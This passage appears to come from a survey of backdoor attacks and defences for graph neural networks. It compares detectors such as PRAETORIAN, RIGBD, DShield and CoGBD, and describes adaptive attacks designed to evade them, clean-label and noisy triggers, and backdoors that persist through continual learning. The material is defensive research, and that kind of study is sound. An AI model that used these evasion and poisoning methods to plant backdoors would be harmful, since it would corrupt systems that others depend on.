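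The OD results more likely depend on whether the defender also filters the nodes that arrive after training. OD's designers filtered these nodes too, which removes a trigger before the model can respond to it. Yang and colleagues applied OD and Prune only during training, to compare all the defences under the same conditions. If OD misses enough triggers in the training graph, the model learns the backdoor, and nothing then removes the triggers on test nodes. Filtering only during training can also lower clean accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' tests on OGB-arxiv, OD reduced GTA's ASR to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 63% to 39%.

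RIGBD doesn't filter new nodes in any of these papers, so something else must explain its results. One possibility is the number of edges that attach each trigger, which differed between experiments with the same attack. Yang and colleagues point to the strength of the attack, but their explanation is inconsistent. They first describe RIGBD as effective against large attacks and brittle against small ones, then attribute its failure to the redundant edges of "high-budget" attacks. The type of network is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three network designs, but when Zhang and colleagues ran RIGBD with GraphSAGE instead of a GCN, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was still only 0.03%.

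Chance may account for some of the intermediate figures. Pan and colleagues report averages over five runs, and their ASR for OD against GTA on Pubmed is exactly 40.00%, which is what they would get if the defence failed completely in two runs and succeeded completely in three. Their 59.56% on Cora is close to what three complete failures would give. If a defence either works or fails completely, and fails 60% of the time, the average of five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain a difference between 60% and 40%, but could hardly explain one between 0.04% and 98%.

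Tuning is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues tuned the attacks to be strong before testing any defence, and chose the defences' settings on validation data without using information about the test triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have either. But accuracy on clean validation data doesn't measure whether a setting stops an attack, so choosing settings this way may favour ones that defend poorly. In all four papers, the group's own defence had the lowest average ASR, which would be expected if researchers know best how to tune their own method.

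Even the agreement between the first two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the numbers may not be independent measurements. Both groups report an ASR of 17.63% and a clean accuracy of 83.06% for Prune against GTA on Cora, although one used 40 target nodes and the other 10. Several other figures for Prune also match to two decimal places, and separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so closely.

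### Why deleting the nodes is not enough

Once a defender has identified most of the backdoored nodes with high precision, the simplest repair is to delete them and train a new model on the rest. Yang and colleagues tried this with the nodes that PRAETORIAN flagged, and the average attack success rate was still 66.07%.

A backdoor can survive on the triggers a detector misses. Its strength depends on how many target nodes are left, while recall measures only the share found. PRAETORIAN found 86.55% of DPGBA's 565 target nodes on OGB-arxiv, which left 76. In tests by Dai and colleagues on the same graph, 80 target nodes were enough to give GTA an attack success rate of 37%.

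Another reason is that some triggers work on models that were never trained on them. Even after Zhang and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the training graph, the ASR on Cora was 34.72%, compared with 14.29% for random guessing.

MAD's only repair step is deletion, so DPGBA's attack success rate of 0.53% against it on Cora probably means that MAD also prunes the test graph, although Zhao and colleagues don't state this.

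Filtering new nodes is a legitimate defence, but the defender has to run the detector again whenever the graph changes, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason to avoid filtering. A fixed cut-off would also delete some genuine new nodes, and the platform may need predictions for those nodes.

### Training the model to avoid the target class

The alternative is to use the flagged nodes as examples of what the model should not do. After finding the suspected target nodes, RIGBD trains a new model with the loss

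L = −Σ log p(i, label of i) + Σ log p(j, t)

The first sum runs over the labelled nodes i that RIGBD did not flag, and is the usual classification loss. The second runs over the flagged nodes j, and p(j, t) is the probability the model gives the target class t for node j. Training lowers the total loss, and with it this probability. The triggers stay attached to the flagged nodes, and the model learns that a node with such a trigger does not belong to the target class. The defender doesn't need to know the flagged nodes' true classes.

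The penalty has no lower limit. It is −0.1 when the target probability p is 0.9, −2.3 at 0.1 and −4.6 at 0.01. Its slope with respect to the target class's score is 1 − p, so the push away from the target class gets stronger as p falls, whereas in ordinary training the push fades as the model approaches the label. The classification loss on the other nodes has to counteract the penalty, and the defender can also give the penalty a smaller weight. Pan and colleagues found that a larger weight lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy, and that 0.1 was usually a good compromise.

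This step makes a defence much less dependent on recall. With the very weak detection settings described in the previous section, RIGBD found only 17.4% of DPGBA's target nodes on OGB-arxiv, or about 98 of 565. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the triggers on those nodes and trained a normal model, the ASR was around 80%, compared with 1.86% when they used the penalty instead. They suggest that the nodes RIGBD finds first have the most effective triggers, and that the remaining triggers are similar enough for the model to learn to resist them too.

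PRAETORIAN applies the penalty to both suspected trigger nodes and target nodes. Yang and colleagues compared the options using the same flagged nodes for each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the attacks.

| Repair | Cora | Pubmed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged nodes and retrain | 62.4% | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| Also penalise the target class for target nodes | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
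| Also penalise it for trigger nodes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy was one or two percentage points higher with the penalty. Most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) came from penalising target nodes, so the penalty can still be effective with a detector that can't find trigger nodes, such as RIGBD.

False alarms do more harm with the penalty, however, because penalising a clean node trains the model to reject a correct label, whereas deleting it only loses some information. This probably explains why PRAETORIAN failed with the top-3% rule. The rule found 98% of the target nodes on Pubmed, but its precision was 5.5%, so it must have flagged around 700 nodes when only 40 were targets. The model was trained to reject hundreds of correct labels along with the planted ones, and the ASR stayed at 66%.

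CoGBD also flags 3% of nodes, yet its ASR is close to zero. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes that have no label, since these may be trigger nodes, and gives each labelled node a weight that depends on its suspicion score s, a number between 0 and 1. The classification loss of an unflagged node counts in proportion to (1 − s)^a, and the penalty on a flagged node in proportion to s^b, where a and b are fixed. A flagged node that is only slightly unusual therefore gets a mild penalty, and an unflagged one that is rather unusual has less influence on training. (In the published formula for s, a minus sign gives the most unusual nodes the lowest scores. This contradicts the description and is presumably a slip.)

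On OGB-arxiv, these weights mainly protected accuracy. When Pan and colleagues removed them, the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.6 points. The weights don't compensate for every mistake, though. When CoGBD flagged 10% of nodes instead of 3%, it still found every target and trigger node, but GTA's ASR rose from 0% to 24%.

CoGBD can also stop an attack without finding any target nodes. With a cut-off of 1%, it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv but none of the target nodes, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The planted labels remained, but CoGBD had cut every trigger's edges, so the model had no trigger to associate with them.

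The ASR doesn't measure whether a repaired model classifies triggered nodes correctly. The penalty only discourages the target class, so the model could move a triggered paper from the attacker's field to another wrong field. That would count as a success for the defence under the ASR, and clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the error because researchers measure it only on nodes without a trigger.

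## What happens to the signals when the attacker knows about them

UGBA was designed to evade Prune, and DPGBA to evade OD, while SPEAR adds no trigger edges for edge-dropping defences to remove. Each of these attacks weakens one signal, and defenders have responded by measuring another. An adaptive attack is a harder test, in which the attacker knows how a detector works and designs the trigger to evade it. If one trigger could suppress every signal, combining more detectors would not help.

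Many researchers don test their defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for images, and found that about 58% considered such an attacker. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this test on MAD. They included the DPGBA attack, but it was designed to fool a different detector. No attack in their experiments is designed to keep feature spread, embedding distances and prediction entropy within normal limits, so the low attack success rates (ASRs) they report for MAD apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

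### Why a trigger must have influence

Yang and colleagues start from something the attacker can't avoid, which is that a trigger has to influence a prediction in order to change it. Let Δ(S) be the change in a target node's class scores when the attacker adds only the trigger nodes in the set S to the clean graph. The whole trigger T then has influence Δ(T), which they split into two parts:

EI = Σ Δ({t}), summed over the trigger nodes t

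IC = Δ(T) − EI

EI (external influence) adds up the effects that the nodes have individually. IC (internal correlation) is the rest, which comes from nodes acting together. The toy example from the first section shows how this works. The target node and its four neighbours score −1 each, and there are three trigger nodes with scores of 3:

| Trigger nodes present | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
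| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Three | 0.5 | 1.5 |

EI = 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2, and IC = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The joint part is negative because each extra trigger node counts for less in a larger average.

The theorem has one premise, that a successful trigger's total influence is at least some detectable amount Θ:

‖Δ(T)‖ ≥ Θ

It concludes that ‖EI‖ or ‖IC‖ must be at least Θ/2, because if both were smaller, they could not add up to Θ.

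This is correct, but it would also be true of three genuine citations, because when any quantity is split in two, one part is at least half of the whole. The theorem establishes where a trigger's influence must be, but it doesn't show that clean nodes have less.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the premise, and Yang and colleagues say only that a successful trigger "typically" meets it. They give no value for Θ. If a node's two highest class scores are 2.0 and 1.9, a shift of just over 0.1 is enough to flip the prediction, and an ordinary neighbour may have that much effect. The guarantee is also weaker for individual nodes. If EI is at least Θ/2 and the trigger has three nodes, the theorem ensures only that one of them has an influence of at least Θ/6.

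### From the theorem to the scores

A defender can't compute EI or IC, because both require knowing which nodes form the trigger. With 50 candidate nodes around a target node, there are more than a quadrillion possible triggers. PRAETORIAN uses its external-influence and internal-correlation scores instead.

The external-influence score differs from EI even in the toy example. EI is the effect of adding one trigger node to a clean graph, which is 0.67 here. The score is computed by hiding one node while the other two are still active, which changes the average by only 0.375. The detector also normally runs on a graph attention network, while the final model is a GCN, so a node could be influential in one and not in the other.

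Yang and colleagues prove a minimum value for this score, but only if the effects of the trigger nodes simply add up, the detector uses the same model as the attack, and hiding a node has the same effect as removing it. Suppose a trigger meets these conditions, has three nodes with three neighbours each, and moves all the predicted probability from one class to another. The guaranteed minimum is then only about 0.07. A change in one neighbour's prediction from 90% to 80% confidence alone contributes about 0.04.

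The link between the scores and the theory is therefore mainly experimental. In the test on 1,000 triggers, the rank correlations were 0.66 for external influence (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.72) and 0.61 for internal correlation (0.53 to 0.67). These associations are real, but loose enough that a trigger could have a large effect and a modest score.

A score that correlates strongly with the exact effect can still fail to detect triggers. For DPGBA on Pubmed, the external-influence score had a correlation of 0.85, but alone it found only 1% of the trigger nodes. The correlation was measured on a sample of triggers and clean subgraphs of the same size. A detector has to rank the trigger nodes against the whole training graph, where a few unusual clean nodes can rank highest.

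### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues built several adaptive attacks. The one-node attacks in the table use 10 target nodes on Cora.

| Attack | What it tries to weaken | ASR before | ASR after | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, partial knowledge of the defence | Differences in trigger nodes' embeddings | 72.3% | 3.0% | 100% |
| DPGBA, full knowledge | Both scores and the selection of nodes | 98.1% | 0.0% | 86% |
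| UGBA, one-node clean-label | Both scores | 92.2% | 6.8% | 84% |
| DPGBA, one-node clean-label | Both scores | 53.7% | 18.1% | 26% |
| UGBA and DPGBA combined, one-node clean-label | Both scores, plus similarity and outlier tests | 21.6% | 13.9% | 18% |
| DPGBA, several target classes | Grouping of suspects by label | 90.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| UGBA, several target classes | Grouping of suspects by label | 96.0% | 2.2% | 92.5% |

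The full-knowledge attacker could run the whole defence repeatedly and keep the triggers that survived it best, but the attack success rate was still zero. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the first round of detection, but the third had a high score. Because PRAETORIAN spreads scores along edges, it could then detect many of the nodes that had escaped.

An informed attacker could do better than this result. The search could change the trigger nodes' features and the links between them, but not the number of nodes. The one-node clean-label attack did better without any search, so an attacker who knew the defence would start with that attack. The full-knowledge attack was also conspicuous because clean accuracy was 71.6% before any defence, compared with 80.4% for the partial-knowledge version.

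One-node clean-label triggers weaken both scores, and PRAETORIAN missed about three-quarters of the DPGBA trigger nodes. Some of the remaining 18.1% may not be due to the backdoor. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, models trained without any poisoned nodes still assigned about 8% to 9% of triggered nodes to the target class. Those experiments used different triggers.

The attacker can't easily build on this weakness. With two trigger nodes instead of one, the DPGBA variant succeeded on 80.3% of nodes without a defence, but PRAETORIAN found 98% of the trigger nodes and the ASR fell to 0.1%. More target nodes also helped the defender:

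| Target nodes | ASR before | ASR after | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7% | 18.1% | 26% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 15.8% | 31% |
| 40 | 67.0% | 0.4% | 59.5% |
| 160 | 81.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% |

Of the attacks tested, the combined attack comes closest to suppressing every signal at once. It uses a single trigger node, which has to resemble the target node, as in UGBA, and look like ordinary data, as in DPGBA. The target node's label is also correct. With 10 target nodes, the attack succeeded on only 21.6% of triggered nodes, even with no defence. With 160 target nodes, the success rate rose to 49%, but PRAETORIAN then found 87% of the trigger nodes.

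That is evidence of a trade-off, but only for attacks adapted from older ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks that other researchers designed for clean labels from the start, because they found no public code. One of these is CGBA, the feature-based attack by Xia and colleagues, which uses neither trigger nodes nor false labels. The experiments described here include no published results for PRAETORIAN, DShield or MAD against CGBA, so it may be a better candidate for an attack that weakens most signals and still works.

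### Large numbers of noisy trigger nodes

An attacker can also stop trying to be inconspicuous. Random noise in the features makes trigger nodes hard to reconstruct from one another, and spreading the influence over many nodes makes each one less important. Yang and colleagues tried this on Cora with up to 100 trigger nodes per target node and up to 160 target nodes. Some of the large attacks still had an attack success rate of at least 80% after the defence.

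These attacks change the graph a great deal. The largest combination adds 16,000 nodes to a training graph of about 2,170. On Pubmed, attacks with high success rates targeted as many as 640 nodes, 16 times the usual number. Clean accuracy isn't a reliable warning sign, because it sometimes stayed close to the undefended model's. Yang and colleagues suggested checking for nodes that suddenly have many neighbours, but did not test this.

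The noise was also many times larger than the normal variation in features. It defeats PRAETORIAN's scores by creating the kind of outlier that MAD's feature check and OD are designed to detect, so either might stop the attack. None of these papers tested the combination.

### Attacks designed against DShield

Yu and colleagues tested DShield, which looks for semantic drift and over-emphasised features, against five attacks that they call adaptive. Three are pairs of existing attacks with different target classes, including LGCB, a dirty-label attack from the same paper as GB-FGSM. The other two are designed to evade DShield. AdaDA, based on UGBA, moves target nodes closer to the target class in a model trained without labels. AdaCA, based on GCBA, reduces the differences that DShield measures after compressing the features with UMAP.

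| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA + LGCB | 97.9% → 0.5% | 88.7% → 0.2% | 93.4% → 0.1% | 66.4% → 2.2% |
| UGBA + GCBA | 88.1% → 3.9% | 91.9% → 2.9% | 57.7% → 0.0% | 45.1% → 0.5% |
| GCBA + PerCBA | 74.8% → 8.5% | 89.0% → 13.4% | 47.1% → 0.2% | 22.2% → 0.1% |
| AdaDA | 84.5% → 4.4% | 88.7% → 32.6% | 94.3% → 0.0% | 86.7% → 5.9% |
| AdaCA | 89.9% → 0.7% | 87.9% → 5.7% | 68.3% → 5.9% | 19.6% → 5.2% |

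The highest attack success rate, 32.6% for AdaDA on Pubmed, could occur without a backdoor, since a model trained on a graph with no poisoned nodes assigned 40.2% of the same kind of triggered nodes to the target class. But the penalty in DShield's final training step normally makes the rate on Pubmed much lower. It had little effect against AdaDA, which suggests that DShield missed many of the target nodes.

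On OGB-arxiv, AdaDA's attack success rate (ASR) was 5.9% with DShield and 0.9% on a model trained without poisoned nodes, so part of the backdoor probably remained. AdaDA also increased the defence's loss of clean accuracy. Under DShield, clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.9% on Cora and from 85.2% to 79.2% on Pubmed.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attacker always optimises against a different model from the defender's. The attacker has to finish the trigger using their own copies of the label-free model and UMAP, and the defender then trains new copies on the finished graph. This argument is plausible, but the mismatch doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail. UGBA's triggers also come from a surrogate model, and they transfer well to the defender's.

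AdaDA and AdaCA each try to hide one of DShield's two signals, but no attack tried to hide both. Yu and colleagues don't report how many target nodes DShield found in these tests, so it isn't clear how much either signal weakened. In both the DShield and PRAETORIAN tests, the researchers designed the attacks on their own defence, and they had less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for an attack that worked.

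### When backdoored and clean inputs don't separate

Research on images had already raised doubts about embedding signals. Many image defences assumed that a backdoored model's internal representations of poisoned images are separate from those of clean images in the same class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that this separation was a property of earlier attacks and that a backdoor doesn't need it. Their attacks greatly reduced the separation and still worked, and defences that depended on it largely failed.

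Researchers then looked for traces elsewhere, and attackers began hiding those too. According to Abad and colleagues, one of these attacks, Adap-Blend, is hard to see in the model's internal representations but not in the images. A later attack, Grond, is hard to see in the images, the representations and the model's parameters. Only 9 of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed measured how well hidden the attacks were.

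The basic lesson also applies to graphs. A backdoored node's embedding only has to fall on the target class's side of the decision boundary, and it can do so in the middle of that class. In the plots by Yu and colleagues, this seemed to happen even with attacks that weren't specifically designed for it.

Graphs give the defender an extra signal when an attacker only adds trigger nodes and a false label. The target node's own features and real neighbours still contradict that label, and DShield looks for this mismatch. AdaDA is designed to remove the mismatch too, with mixed success. Clean-label attacks don't create it.

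Yang and colleagues adapted an idea from Qi's group to graphs by making the triggers in the training graph weaker than those used later. Before PRAETORIAN was applied, the attack success rate ranged from 73% to 91%. PRAETORIAN reduced it to zero in all five versions of the attack, even one in which it found only two-thirds of the trigger nodes. But PRAETORIAN doesn't rely on backdoored nodes forming a separate group, so this result is little evidence of whether embedding-based detectors such as MAD or DShield would work against the attack.

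### When a backdoor is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender can't tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack, because both are patterns that a model learns to associate with a class.

Suppose that in a citation network, the papers from one field's main workshop all cite the same three short, similar editorials. A model would learn to associate the editorials with that field. Hiding them would change some predictions, and an autoencoder could easily reconstruct one from the other two. Suppose an attacker had instead planted three nodes with the same features, edges and labels. The two graphs would be identical, so any detector that uses only the graph must give the same result for both.

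This argument doesn't depend on images, so it applies fully to graphs. Detection can still be possible if defenders add assumptions. Khaddaj's group later assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and built a detector with guarantees under that condition. A one-node clean-label trigger that works only about half the time might not satisfy it.

Later graph defences also rely on assumptions. DShield assumes that the attacker controls no more than about half the nodes with any label. PRAETORIAN assumes that a trigger has a detectable influence and that enough suspicious nodes share a label. An attacker who knows these assumptions can try to break them, as the small clean-label attacks do with PRAETORIAN. In the citation example, knowing when each node appeared or who created it can separate the two cases, because the graphs are then no longer identical.

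### Rules from chemistry

Defenders can also base their assumptions on knowledge of what the graph represents, which can reveal triggers that statistical tests miss. Nguyen and colleagues test this on the classification of whole molecules, not single nodes. They run their validity check, ChemGuard, before training and again before the trained model classifies a molecule, and they count a rejected test molecule as a failed attack.

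The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the check on four standard datasets. ChemBack, the researchers' own attack, uses only valid molecules.

| Attack | BBBP | BACE | SIDER | Tox21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 60.7% → 47.8% | 67.2% → 15.4% | 86.2% → 53.1% | 97.1% → 22.8% |
| DPGBA | 69.2% → 52.9% | 55.7% → 16.5% | 49.7% → 45.3% | 52.8% → 18.5% |
| ChemBack | 69.4% → 69.4% | 98.9% → 98.9% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 81.8% → 81.8% |

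ChemGuard accepted only about 5% to 26% of the poisoned training molecules from the older attacks. On SIDER, it reduced UGBA's attack success rate from 86% to 53%. DShield reduced it only to 82%, but RIGBD reduced it to 41%, so the chemical rules don't beat every statistical defence.

On BBBP, UGBA had an ASR of 47.8% with the check in place, so at least that share of triggered test molecules must have passed it. Only 13% of UGBA's poisoned training molecules passed, and it is unclear why the test molecules did so much more often.

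The statistical defences also barely affect ChemBack, whose attacker knows the validity rules. On SIDER, its ASR was still 96.4% with DShield and 92.7% with RIGBD, partly because the attack favours triggers that make a molecule resemble the target class. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this preference, the attack worked about as well without a statistical defence, but an outlier test on the model's internal representations cut its ASR on SIDER to 39%, compared with 98.5% for the full attack. ChemBack thus overcame two separate obstacles, validity and statistical resemblance, with little loss of strength, whereas the combined one-node attack on Cora lost most of its strength.

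### Backdoors that outlast the poisoned data

Most detectors in this field need the poisoned training graph. In continual learning, the same model trains on one task after another, and the data from early tasks may no longer be available when someone checks the model.

Older graph backdoors tend to fade as a model learns new tasks. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight of them over 35 tasks on CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, and found that their ASRs fell. This result doesn't establish that regular updates remove backdoors in general.

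Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor can survive continual learning, because the mechanisms that stop a model forgetting earlier tasks can also preserve a backdoor closely tied to what the model learned from clean data. Their attack, BadGCL, exploits these mechanisms. The attacker acts only during the first task, and all later training is clean. Across four benchmarks, the backdoor kept working over later tasks with a limited loss of clean accuracy, and it withstood several existing defences.

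The attacker in this study has much more power than those in most of the others. During the first task, the attacker knows the model, can manipulate its training directly, and can poison the data. A platform that trains its own model from start to finish faces a weaker threat.

A defender who takes over the model later, however, may no longer have the target nodes and their planted labels. RIGBD, DShield and PRAETORIAN all start from labelled target nodes in the training graph, so they would have nothing to find in later, clean data. The defender would have to keep the early data for inspection, examine the model itself, or wait for new nodes with triggers attached.
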